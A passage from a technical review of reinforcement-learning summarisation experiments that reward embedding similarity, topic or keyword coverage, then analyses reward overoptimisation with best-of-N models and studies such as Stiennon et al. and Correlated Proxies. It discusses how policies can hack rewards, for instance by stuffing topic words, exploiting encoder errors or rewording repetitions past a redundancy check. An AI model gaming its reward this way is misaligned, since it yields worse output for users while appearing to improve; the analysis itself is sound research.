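Beken Fikri and colleagues ran the most direct test of a whole-summary similarity reward, and included the control that the BERTScore study lacked in its human comparison. They trained mT5, a multilingual language model, on Turkish news summaries for 15 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each version for one more epoch, either on likelihood alone or on a mixed loss with 95 per cent of the weight on a reward. The reward was either ROUGE-L or the similarity score from the bi-encoder or cross-encoder.

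The extra epoch hardly changed the scores. On a scale of 100, the policy trained with the bi-encoder reward averaged 66.68 on that reward, against 66.39 after likelihood training alone. For the cross-encoder, the averages were 59.29 and 59.23. This fits the earlier calculation that the likelihood loss can outweigh the reward despite the reward's nominal weight of 95 per cent.

Five native speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 5, again without the reference. Half the articles tested the bi-encoder reward and half the cross-encoder reward.

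| Articles | Training | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder set (25) | Likelihood only | 3.02 | 3.18 | 2.99 |
| | ROUGE-L reward | 2.93 | 3.18 | 2.88 |
| | Bi-encoder reward | 3.12 | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Cross-encoder set (25) | Likelihood only | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| | ROUGE-L reward | 3.11 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| | Cross-encoder reward | 3.03 | 3.54 | 3.30 |
| All 50 | Likelihood only | 2.94 | 3.18 | 3.07 |
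| | ROUGE-L reward | 3.02 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| | Similarity reward | 3.08 | 3.47 | 3.20 |

Over all 50 articles, the policies trained on similarity rewards scored higher than the ROUGE-L policy on every quality. Their lead was smallest on relevance, the rating closest to coverage, at 0.06 points. However, the cross-encoder policy scored lower on relevance than the ROUGE-L policy on the same articles.

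These differences are small next to the spread of the ratings, whose standard deviations run from about 1.3 to 1.6 for the individual qualities. If the 250 ratings behind each average were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two averages would be about 0.23 points. No lead over ROUGE-L in the pooled ratings is that large, but the 0.29-point lead in consistency over likelihood training is larger. The margin is rough because the same people rated the same articles in every version.

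Agreement among the raters was also poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17 for relevance, 0.18 for fluency and 0.22 for consistency. Beken Fikri and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the workload of 150 summaries. They also sampled only articles for which every model had written a different summary. This makes differences between the models easier to see, but the average effect over all articles is probably smaller.

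Two of the published examples are more informative about the reward than the averages are. One article reports that someone hung two dead squirrels from a walnut tree, and the reference mentions both the discovery and the police search for the culprits. The likelihood-only summary covers just the discovery and has a bi-encoder similarity of 0.63, while the bi-encoder policy's summary covers both facts and scores 0.90, so the reward favoured better coverage here. The ROUGE-L policy's summary wrongly states that the residents who found the squirrels took them down, when the article says crews who came to the scene did. It still scores 0.65, slightly above the accurate likelihood-only summary, perhaps because it begins a sentence about the police before the length limit cuts it off.

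In the other example, the likelihood-only model summarised an article about a robbery in Tbilisi. The summary called the city the capital of Italy and reported three arrests where the article has one. The bi-encoder gave this summary a score of 0.69, above the likelihood-only model's average of 0.66 on the whole test set.

### An encoder trained on answers

General sentence encoders learn to recognise similar sentences, so a natural improvement is to train one on longer texts that serve the same purpose. Nath, Bhattacharyya and Khadilkar (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Replaces Supervision* for query-focused summarisation, where the summary must answer a question about the document. They collected posts and replies from Reddit and trained an encoder to predict whether two passages answer the same question. The reward is the cosine similarity between the encoder's embeddings of the generated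 summary and the reference summary.

This trains the encoder on whole passages, but two replies to the same question can contradict each other and still count as a matching pair. The training therefore does little to make the encoder separate right answers from wrong ones on the same subject. It also used the dot product of the two vectors, which depends on their lengths. The cosine reward ignores length, so it discards any information the encoder learned to store in it.

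Nath and colleagues trained versions of the language model BART on ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions. Two annotators then judged 50 of each version's answers to questions about Wikipedia articles and school textbooks. The table shows the average of their judgements and the mean answer length over all 250 test questions.

| Reward | Correct | Fluency (0 to 4) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
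| None (likelihood training) | 27% | 3.10 | 96 |
| ROUGE-L | 35% | 3.32 | 234 |
| ROUGE-L and a general sentence encoder (two versions) | 21%, 24% | 3.25, 3.28 | 234, 235 |
| Passage encoder only | 27% | 3.05 | 235 |
| ROUGE-L and passage encoder | 46% | 3.47 | 233 |

The passage encoder did well only when combined with ROUGE-L. Alone, it produced no more correct answers than likelihood training. General sentence encoders seem to have made the reward worse, since adding either one to ROUGE-L lowered correctness. ROUGE-L may have checked exact terms in a way the embedding could not, but the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

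The 46 per cent figure is also uncertain. The difference in correctness from likelihood training had a p-value of 0.077. The lead over ROUGE-L alone was 24 correct answers to 19 according to one annotator and 22 to 16 according to the other. Each version was trained only once.

All the policies trained with rewards produced summaries of about 235 words, while the human-written summaries averaged 116. Output was capped at 256 tokens, so many summaries probably ended only because they reached the limit. ROUGE-L cannot be the sole cause of the extra length, because the policy trained with only the passage-encoder reward produced summaries just as long. Nath and colleagues suggest that adding relevant content also raises semantic similarity. A reward based on a reference should in principle discourage padding, but here it did not keep the summaries close to the reference's length.

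The policies learned to use the document. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, the passage-encoder policy's ROUGE-L fell from 40.4 to 23.6. The likelihood model's ROUGE-L fell much less, from 26.4 to 21.0, and that model often answered from general knowledge. With the right document, the passage-encoder policy had a slightly higher ROUGE-L than the policy trained on ROUGE-L (40.4 against 39.1), but the annotators marked fewer of its answers correct.

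### A similarity loss without reinforcement learning

SemSim, one of the systems in Bhandari and colleagues' data, seems at first to support similarity training more strongly. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (Yoon, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) started from a BART model already trained on CNN/DailyMail and added a score from a frozen BERT network to the likelihood loss. The score's gradient passed directly back into the summariser, so training did not use reinforcement learning. ROUGE-L rose from 40.82 to 41.53.

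In the human evaluation, 95 crowd workers rated summaries of 50 articles in groups, and Yoon and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale of 100. SemSim scored 74.54 for relevance, BART 70.71 and the human-written references 55.96. The references also scored lowest for readability and for "creativity", meaning how much a summary used its own wording. SemSim's lead over BART was larger for creativity (65.11 to 60.14) and negligible for readability.

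However, the formula does not measure similarity. It joins the embeddings of the reference and the generated summary end to end and multiplies the result by a row of fixed weights. Splitting those weights into one part for each text gives

score = w₁ · e(reference) + w₂ · e(summary) + b

For any one article, the first term is constant, so training can raise the score only through the second term, and w₂ does not depend on the reference. If the program used another article's reference with the same generated text, this part of the loss would push the summary in the same direction. With a cosine, the direction would depend on the reference, because a cosine multiplies the two embeddings together.

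The weights come from the reward that Böhm and colleagues fitted to human ratings. SemSim is therefore closer to training on a learned score of summary quality, with the reference used in the likelihood loss. It was also trained for six epochs beyond the BART checkpoint, and Yoon and colleagues report no version trained on likelihood alone for those epochs. For both reasons, SemSim's good ratings are weak evidence for embedding similarity as a reward.

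### Embedding rewards with GRPO

Recent experiments use larger models and GRPO. Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, which is not summarisation. They used an existing encoder without fitting it to human ratings, whereas Li, Chang and colleagues fitted their learned reward, PrefBERT, to such ratings. All versions of Pappone and colleagues' model also received rewards for a correct answer, the right format and written-out reasoning.

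Three language models compared the explanations in pairs. On the Elo scale, which is calculated from wins and losses, the embedding reward scored 1,554, embedding plus ROUGE-L 1,542, ROUGE-L 1,507 and a reward from a language-model judge 1,481. The embedding reward's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of direct comparisons, and its 12-point lead over the combination to about 52 per cent. Accuracy was nearly the same for the embedding, ROUGE-L and judge rewards, at 0.58.

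This result is hard to attribute to meaning alone. Pappone and colleagues added the rescaled cosine to the other rewards without weights, and they acknowledge that rewards with different ranges can affect the total unequally. If ROUGE-L varied less than the cosine, explanation quality had more influence on the total in the embedding version, as well as being measured differently.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Tibetan headlines, a task closer to summarisation. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B brief supervised training, then applied GRPO with eight samples per article. They compared the result with a model that had supervised training on all the data.

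| Headline model | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief supervised training | 0.220 | 0.577 | not compared |
| GRPO with embedding reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 51.2% |
| Full supervised training | 0.310 | 0.650 | 35.1% |

GRPO improved on its starting point, but full supervised training reached a slightly higher similarity without optimising for it. The language-model judge still preferred the GRPO headlines, so higher average similarity to the references cannot explain its preference. The paper describes these headlines as "more human-preferred", although no Tibetan reader rated them.

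On translation, the same judge preferred full supervised training by 59.2 to 33.5 per cent. The supervised model lost more of its Chinese reading comprehension, scoring 41.8 against 47.0 for the GRPO model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the GRPO model's smaller loss to the semantic reward and GRPO's limits on each update. But supervised training used a learning rate 40 times higher and three passes through the data instead of one. Smaller updates could explain much of the difference, whatever the reward.

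### When a policy's own reward is the yardstick

Three of the summarisation experiments used human judges to compare an embedding-based reward with a ROUGE reward. The BERTScore study and the Turkish experiment both favour the embedding reward used without ROUGE, while Nath and colleagues found an advantage only when they combined the two. These results are real evidence that embedding rewards can beat ROUGE, but they come from one fairly large crowd comparison against a system that produced very repetitive summaries, and two evaluations of 50 items each, one of them on a model trained for a single extra epoch.

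Most of the other reported gains are in automatic scores, some of which were also the training reward. Training a policy to raise a similarity score will usually raise it, whether the policy learns to cover more of the reference or to exploit the encoder's errors. Beken Fikri and colleagues took higher similarity scores as a sign of better overall quality because the scores had correlated with human ratings, but they had measured that correlation on summaries from a model that had not been trained on the scores.

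Each of their two encoders can score the policy trained on the other, which is a somewhat better check. The policy trained with the bi-encoder reward scored 59.34 on the cross-encoder, against 59.14 for likelihood training. The policy trained with the cross-encoder reward scored 66.57 on the bi-encoder, against 66.48 for likelihood training. The gains carry over, but they are tiny, and both encoders come from the same Turkish BERT and the same training data, so they may share errors that would also carry over.

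An encoder can also give generic summaries higher scores than they deserve, whichever system produces them, as cosine similarity did with the averaging baseline in *Sentence Embeddings as an intermediate target in end-to-end summarisation*. If a policy drifts towards such summaries, its score will improve when it is evaluated with the same encoder that supplied the reward.

The translation experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues shows that such a comparison may settle little. They trained the model with several combinations of rewards and ranked the results by embedding similarity. The embedding reward with a check for the right language scored highest, at 0.716, and BLEU with the language check scored 0.638. Adding the embedding reward to BLEU and the language check lowered similarity to 0.618, even though training now rewarded it directly. Unstable training or a conflict between the rewards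 could explain this. BLEU and the embedding reward without the language check scored only 0.231, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

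## Training experiments that reward similarity to the source document

A source-based reward needs no reference summaries, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, their score SUPERT could score an unlimited number of summaries for training. But a full copy of the source would get the highest similarity score, so every experiment below also limits summary length, and its results depend on that limit as well as on the reward.

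### Deleting words from a sentence

Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues trained a small network, DistilRoBERTa, to label each word piece in a sentence as keep or drop. It labels all the pieces at once, and its output always consists of the sentence's own words in their original order. The reward is the average of fluency, source similarity and length described earlier. The training data were sentences from news articles, without any summaries.

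Training followed the self-critical method, except that for each sentence the program drew 100 random sets of keep-or-delete decisions and learned only from the one with the highest reward. With few samples, policies more often ended up copying the opening words up to the desired length, which raised the reward only a little. Drawing 100 samples made training more likely to find a better strategy.

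For comparison, Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues ran a hill-climbing search on each test sentence. The search maximises the same fluency and similarity rewards, but fixes the number of words instead of using a length reward. It starts with a random selection of words, swaps one kept word for one deleted word, and accepts the swap if the reward does not fall. The table compares both methods with reference compressions that were either written by humans or built automatically. F1 measures the words shared with the reference, and higher is better throughout.

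| Test set | Measure | Search | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | F1 | 0.637 | 0.711 |
| Gigaword | ROUGE-1 | 28.00 | 29.14 |
| DUC2004 | ROUGE-1 recall | 27.40 | 25.27 |
| Broadcast | F1 | 0.792 | 0.787 |
| BNC | F1 | 0.768 | 0.765 |

The search reached higher fluency and similarity rewards than the policy fairly early in its 2,000 steps, but it won clearly only on DUC2004 and lost by 0.074 on the Google set. A higher reward therefore did not always mean a better compression. Similarity tends to rise with length, which could affect the reward comparison, but the outputs were almost equally long on the Google set, at 11.0 words for the search and 10.8 for the policy.

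Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues suggest three reasons for the discrepancy. The hard length limit may have hurt the search, which had to return exactly 11 words even when a good compression needed 9 or 13. The rewards may not match what the evaluation measures. The policy may also have learned useful behaviour during training that the reward does not capture. They did not test these explanations separately. The hard limit can't fully explain the discrepancy, since the search had the same limit on DUC2004 and did better there.

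The policy takes more of its words from the beginning of the sentence than the search does. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues suspect that choosing early words reliably earns a high reward, because the search also favours them, though less strongly, and neither method is designed to favour any position. Favouring early words often helps with news writing, but in text with a different structure it could cause the policy to leave out the main point of a sentence.

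Some published outputs suggest which errors the reward fails to detect. One original sentence says that Laurie had a passion and warmth "for people rather than the state". The policy shortened the ending to "for people", while the search produced "for the state", which reverses the meaning. Another search output ends "western galilee israel israel". The policy also cut off a comparison of men's and women's attendance at arts events after "33.1", and about 6 per cent of its outputs contained split or merged words, such as "def" from "defuse".

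The reference compressions are independent of the reward, so the gain on the Google set is evidence of better word selection. But the experiment did not measure coverage and redundancy separately, because F1 and ROUGE combine missing content and unnecessary words in one number and nobody rated the outputs.

### Writing new short sentences

In *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a similar reward to train a model that writes its own words. They first trained the language model T5 to restore scrambled sentences to a requested length. They then applied the self-critical method, rewarding similarity to the source, fluency and adherence to the requested length. The model wrote each summary at several lengths, and they also rewarded it for making the weaker versions resemble the better ones.

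The similarity reward came from sent2vec, an older encoder based on word vectors. Hyun and colleagues then measured similarity to the source with Sentence-BERT, so the encoder in the evaluation was not the one in training. These are the results for eight-word summaries of Gigaword articles:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|
| First eight words of the source | 21.40 | 0.856 |
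| Hill-climbing search from earlier work | 26.01 | 0.836 |
| T5 before reinforcement learning | 23.54 | 0.855 |
| T5 after reinforcement learning | 29.09 | 0.875 |

Reinforcement learning raised both scores. But the first eight words of the source were more similar to the full source than the search's summaries were, even though those eight words scored 4.6 points lower on ROUGE-1. A policy could therefore get a fairly high similarity score just by cutting the sentence off. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues saw the same shortcut when they drew too few samples.

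Hyun and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed, which few studies in this area do. ROUGE-1 fell from 29.09 to 26.31 without the similarity reward and to 27.28 without the fluency reward. Replacing the similarity reward with one for reconstructing the source word by word gave 26.26, no better than having no content reward. Using Sentence-BERT instead of sent2vec during training raised ROUGE-1 to 29.99. At least for single sentences, then, rewarding source similarity improved ROUGE-1 beyond what fluency and length control achieved, and a better encoder improved it further.

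Three native speakers then compared 100 ten-word summaries from Hyun and colleagues' model with those of two earlier systems, judging how well each preserved the source's content. By majority vote, the model won 52 comparisons against the hill-climbing search, lost 17 and tied 31. Against a faster model trained on the search's outputs, it won 69 and lost 27. The judges also found its summaries more fluent than the search's, although the automatic fluency score had favoured the search.

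This is the best human evidence for a source-embedding reward among these studies, and the judges' ratings of preserved content come close to measuring coverage. But it does not isolate the reward's effect. The two competing systems could only delete words, and one of them also searched for summaries with high similarity to the source. Hyun and colleagues also used the rewards after training, to choose the final summary from several candidates. The judges did not see summaries from the version without the similarity reward, and they did not rate redundancy.

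### A makeshift reference from the opening sentences

A reward can avoid crediting every detail of the source by comparing the summary only with selected sentences. Gao and colleagues used one such reward, SUPERT, to train a summariser that builds a summary from sentences in ten news articles on the same topic. SUPERT's makeshift reference consisted of the first 10 sentences of each article for TAC-2008 and the first 15 for TAC-2009. They also trained the summariser with two other rewards that need no human-written references. One compares the distribution of words in the summary with that in the articles. The other, REAPER, is based on maximal marginal relevance, which scores a sentence by its relevance minus its similarity to sentences already selected.

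| Reward | ROUGE-2, TAC-2008 | ROUGE-2, TAC-2009 |
|---|---|---|
| REAPER | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| Word distribution | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SUPERT | 0.102 | 0.103 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs, and SUPERT's lead is modest but statistically significant. The three rewards rank in the same order by their correlation with human scores on TAC-2008, so in this case a better metric was also a better reward. Gao and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

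The makeshift references relied partly on human ratings, because the settings used, ten and fifteen opening sentences, were those that had agreed best with human scores on the same two datasets. A developer with a new collection of documents would have no such scores to guide the choice. Because the sentences were chosen by position, the results also do not show that embeddings alone can find the important ones.

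ROUGE compared the summaries with human-written references, which the reward never used, so it checked content independently of the reward. But ROUGE barely measures redundancy. REAPER was the only one of the three based on an explicit rule against repetition, and it had the lowest ROUGE-2. Its summaries may still have been less repetitive than the others, but Gao and colleagues did not measure repetition.

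### Matching topics with GRPO

Li, Xu and colleagues tested their Topic-F1 reward on two much larger collections. Multi-News has 44,972 training examples, each with several news articles on one event. Multi-XScience has 30,369, and the task is to write a related-work paragraph from the abstracts of a paper and the papers it cites. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, using GRPO, which compared eight summaries per input. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same model listed the topics.

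The table gives the Multi-News results. Topic coverage and precision are the two halves of the reward. A runaway output repeats itself until it is extremely long, typically more than 2,500 tokens. Every version trained by reinforcement learning also received the length reward.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Topic coverage | Topic precision | Runaway outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no further training | 27.22 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 1.37% |
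| Large model, no further training | 37.09 | 0.538 | 0.672 | not reported |
| Human-preference reward | 33.07 | 0.492 | 0.583 | 0.07% |
| Topic reward | 39.62 | 0.540 | 0.676 | 0.12% |
| Supervised training | 43.24 | 0.529 | 0.665 | 3.92% |
| ROUGE reward | 41.43 | 0.533 | 0.670 | 0.52% |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.51 | 0.543 | 0.683 | 0.14% |

The topic reward raised ROUGE-1 by more than 12 points without using reference summaries, and the small model outperformed one 14 times its size. Some of this gain may come from the length reward, because ROUGE penalises summaries much longer or shorter than the reference. The comparison includes no model trained on the length reward alone. The human-preference reward is also a weak baseline, because scoring whole documents with it took too long and Li, Xu and colleagues gave it only lists of topic phrases instead of the articles.

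Human ratings of the topic phrases add to the doubt about where the gain comes from. Two graduate annotators rated phrases for ten documents on a scale of 1 to 5. The large model's phrases scored 5.0 on all four criteria, while the small model's scored 2.8 for coverage and 2.4 for specificity. Yet a policy trained with the small model's phrases reached a ROUGE-1 of 38.63, only a point below the policy trained with the large model's. Either the reward works almost as well with poor topic labels, or much of the improvement has another source. The study collected no other human ratings, so it has none for the summaries.

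Li, Xu and colleagues also trained policies on coverage alone and on precision alone. On Multi-News, the coverage-only policy reached a topic coverage of 0.543, against 0.542 for the full reward in the same comparison, but its precision was lower (0.671 against 0.681). On Multi-XScience, its coverage was slightly lower than with the full reward (0.554 against 0.558). Dropping precision from the reward therefore gained almost no coverage. The full reward also gave the best average ROUGE on both datasets, with a clearer lead on Multi-XScience.

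GPT-4.1 compared pairs of summaries, 100 per dataset, in both orders. On Multi-News it chose the topic-trained policy's summary over the untrained small model's in 148 of 200 comparisons, and over the supervised model's in 121. Because GPT-4.1 was instructed to choose the summary whose topics better fitted the source documents, it judged much the same property as the reward, and a summary could win despite being repetitive or badly written.

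The judge also favoured copied text. On Multi-XScience it chose the untrained model over the supervised one in 160 of 200 comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues noticed that the untrained model often reproduced much of a source's first paragraph, which may have made its summaries read more smoothly. The supervised model tended to repeat citation markers.

Two of them also read 200 randomly chosen summaries from the trained policies to check for stuffing with topic words, an obvious way to exploit the reward. They found none, and attributed this partly to the length reward, which encourages the policy to stop before it starts repeating itself. The true rate could still be up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The low rates of runaway output support their explanation. The rate was lowest with the human-preference reward, which does not involve topic matching but was also used alongside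 the length reward.

ROUGE is therefore the only fully independent measure of coverage in this study. There are two partial ones for redundancy, the authors' reading and the count of runaway outputs. Both would detect a summary that keeps repeating a phrase, but the count would miss one that states the same fact twice in different words.

### Spreading a summary evenly over its sources

Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, took a more direct approach to covering several documents. Their reward uses shared phrases instead of embeddings, but it shows why the definition of coverage matters. For each source document, they calculate the share of the summary's words that belong to phrases also found in that document. This differs from coverage as used so far, because a summary consisting of one copied sentence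 could score 1 for the document that sentence came from.

They then divide the average of these shares by their standard deviation. If v is the result, the coverage reward is

(v(summary) − v(reference)) / v(summary)

multiplied by the summary's length relative to the reference's. This favours evenness so strongly that it can outweigh the amount of overlap. Suppose a summary has shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 with three documents. The mean is 0.40, the standard deviation 0.10 and v is 4. A summary with shares of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 has half the average overlap, but its v is 10. If the reference also has a v of 4 and all three texts are equally long, the first summary gets a reward of zero and the second gets 0.6.

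Parnell and colleagues added this coverage reward to ROUGE-L against the reference summary. They used the combined reward to fine-tune a model already trained by maximum likelihood, with only about 1,000 further examples. Because ROUGE-L was part of the reward, they also evaluated with METEOR, which accepts synonyms and different word forms. Adding the coverage reward to ROUGE-L raised METEOR from 29.98 to 30.53 on Multi-News. On WCEP, a dataset with up to 100 articles per event, METEOR rose from 30.57 to 32.21, but ROUGE-L fell from 33.13 to 32.37.

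Parnell and colleagues attribute the METEOR gains to better coverage of the sources. The coverage reward raised phrase overlap with the source documents fairly evenly, regardless of their position in the set. ROUGE between the summary and each document also rose, by more than 4 points for the last document. ROUGE is a somewhat separate check, but copying more phrases would raise both measures. METEOR also weights recall more than precision, so longer summaries could have contributed to the gains.

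More overlap did not always mean better summaries. When Parnell and colleagues tried a larger version of the small network that reduces noise in the updates, average phrase overlap rose from 0.485 to 0.504, but average ROUGE against the references fell from 30.09 to 29.91. They describe low redundancy as a main requirement for summaries of several documents, but they measured only word overlap and coverage, and no one rated the summaries.

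### Explicit coverage rewards in 2026

More recent experiments reward coverage through keywords, reconstruction or prediction, and some evaluate the summaries with measures not used in training. In *MMLDSum-LLM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise long documents with images. Half the reward was for matching keywords from the source, and the rest was for ROUGE, length and similarity to image captions. They found that rewarding keyword coverage alone made summaries longer and filled them with peripheral names.

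In a separate measure of coverage, GPT-4o split the reference and generated summaries into individual claims and matched them. Adding GRPO to ordinary supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of reference claims in its summaries from 0.46 to 0.54. The share of generated claims that matched the reference barely changed, at 0.69 and 0.70, so the model had not simply added more claims of every kind. With the full method, an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 0.73 to 0.85, but the supervised stage had changed too.

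This is stronger evidence on coverage than a rise in the reward itself, though it is not wholly independent, because the ROUGE part of the reward used the same reference summaries. The nearest measure of redundancy is conciseness as scored by language models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average conciseness score given by GPT-5 from 3.45 to 3.70, so conciseness did not fall as coverage improved.

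Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, dropped similarity between the summary and the source as a reward. They trained a small model to summarise the work history of an AI agent, such as its web searches or code changes. They hid about half of the history, and a second, frozen model tried to reconstruct the hidden parts from the summary and the visible text. A language-model judge then scored how much of the hidden text the reconstruction recovered and how much of the reconstruction was correct. A summary that kept most of the history would do well on this test, so they subtracted a penalty for length.

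Agents were scored on tasks they completed using the summaries, which is a good independent test of whether the summaries kept useful information. On web-search questions, agents scored 0.48 with the trained summariser, 0.29 with the same small model before training and 0.52 with the full history. On software repairs, the figures were 0.59, 0.51 and 0.63. The trained summaries were longer, though. In the software tasks they were 31 per cent of the history's length, compared with 23 per cent before training, and the extra length probably accounts for part of the gain.

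A summary can also contain more information without being more useful. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read a scientific paper in pieces and update a summary of at most 500 tokens after each piece. The reward is dense in the sense that every update receives a score. One part of the reward measures how much the summary helps a separate model predict the answers to later questions, and the other measures how well the text just read supports the summary.

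Training with these rewards alone raised the average number of claims per summary that the paper supported from 33.0 to 63.4, but GPT-4.1 found the summaries more useful than the untrained model's in only 47.0 per cent of comparisons. When Jeong and colleagues added a reward for answering the questions correctly, the average fell to 54.0, but GPT-4.1 preferred the summaries in 72.9 per cent of comparisons. The score on multiple-choice questions, with points deducted for wrong guesses, rose from 50.3 to 66.4 per cent. The length limit was the same throughout, so the summaries differed in which facts they kept.

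None of these three rewards directly penalises repetition. They rely on length limits, under which a repeated fact takes up space that another fact could have used. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores redundancy separately for every pair of candidate sentences, alongside coverage and factual support, but it uses these scores to select sentences that a model has already written. A policy trained on such a penalty could learn to reword its repetitions until the encoder no longer rated them as similar.

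## What happens to quality as the reward is optimised harder

A policy that learned to reword its repetitions would keep raising its reward without writing better summaries, and it might learn to do this only late in training. Most of the experiments so far report only one stopping point per reward, so they cannot show whether further training would have made the summaries better or worse. To find out, researchers have to vary the strength of optimisation and have people judge the summaries at each level.

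The simplest way to optimise the reward is best-of-N selection, which draws N summaries of a document and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, and a larger N means stronger optimisation.

### What a correlation of 0.33 predicts

Suppose that reward and human-judged quality are jointly normal across a policy's summaries of one article, with correlation r. A summary whose reward is u standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality r × u standard deviations above the mean. The highest reward among 100 random summaries is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The cosine scores that Böhm and colleagues tested correlated with human ratings at about 0.33, so the summary with the highest reward would be 0.33 × 2.51, or 0.83, standard deviations better than average in quality, compared with 2.51 if it were chosen by quality itself. Picking the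 best of 14 summaries by reward would improve quality about as much as picking the better of two by quality.

In this model, more selection always improves quality, but only a little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows why. If the reward equals quality plus independent normal noise, a fixed share of every gain in reward is a gain in quality. That share is r², the variance of quality divided by the variance of the reward, which is 11 per cent here. If quality falls as selection increases, something other than this noise must be the cause.

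### Rare summaries that the correlation misses

The normal model assumes that reward and quality are related in the same way for extreme summaries as for ordinary ones. Suppose instead that one summary in 1,000 belongs to a flawed type, perhaps a string of the article's key terms, whose reward is 5 standard deviations above average and whose quality is 3 standard deviations below. In the earlier GRPO example, where the mean cosine was 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.0224, such a summary would have a cosine of 0.94.

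The flawed type lowers the overall correlation only from 0.33 to 0.31, and about nine in ten test sets of 100 summaries would contain no example of it. It has a much larger effect on best-of-N selection. The table gives the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations.

| N | Chosen by quality | Chosen by reward, normal model | Chosen by reward, with the flawed type | Chance of choosing the flawed type |
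|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.07 | −1.50 | 63% |

Quality peaks at a little under 40 draws and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Best-of-N always draws from the starting policy, but reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy to make highly rewarded summaries more probable, so a type of summary that began as one in 1,000 can become common. The policy can also start to produce summaries that the starting model would almost never have written, and nobody has measured the correlation on those.

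Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this problem. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true quality on the starting policy's outputs, and hacking occurs when optimising it leaves true quality lower than at the start. They also prove how much improvement the correlation guarantees. With both gains in standard deviations,

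quality gain ≥ (1/r) × (reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs is from the old one. For best-of-N it equals N²/(2N − 1) − 1. With normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.33, the guaranteed gain is 0.06 for two draws, 0.01 for three and −0.12 for four. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a tighter bound, but it becomes positive under exactly the same condition. Beyond three draws, then, quality may well keep rising, but a correlation of 0.33 cannot guarantee it.

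### ROUGE and learned rewards under best-of-N

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary a person would prefer. They then drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three learned rewards. Finally, they asked the labellers how often they preferred the selected summary to the human-written reference.

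With ROUGE, the preference rate peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the learned rewards, and it fell faster after the peak. All the summaries came from the same model, so the difference comes only from the scores.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different judges picked the same summary from a pair written by the same model. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

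| Model that wrote the summaries | Two labellers | ROUGE and a labeller | Largest learned reward and a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 57.7% | 70.8% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 49.9% | 62.3% |

The last model was trained on a learned reward, not on ROUGE, so its training did not reward exploiting ROUGE's faults. ROUGE's agreement with the labellers still fell to chance, because the summaries had changed. This is the most direct evidence that agreement measured on one policy's summaries need not hold for another's. The pairs were probably harder to judge as well, since the labellers agreed less with one another, but their agreement was still 10 points above chance, with a standard error of 6 points. Choosing the longer summary matched the labellers' preference 55.8 per cent of the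 time, more often than ROUGE did.

The learned rewards had the same problem when optimised harder. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an earlier version of their reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method related to GRPO, and varied the KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, human preference fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, until higher predictions corresponded to worse summaries. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and poor but gave the rough gist of the posts. An encoder might therefore have scored them highly too, but Stiennon and colleagues did not test one, and Gehrmann notes that they left out the semantic-similarity metrics available at the time.

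### Distance from the starting model

Collecting human ratings at every level of optimisation is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

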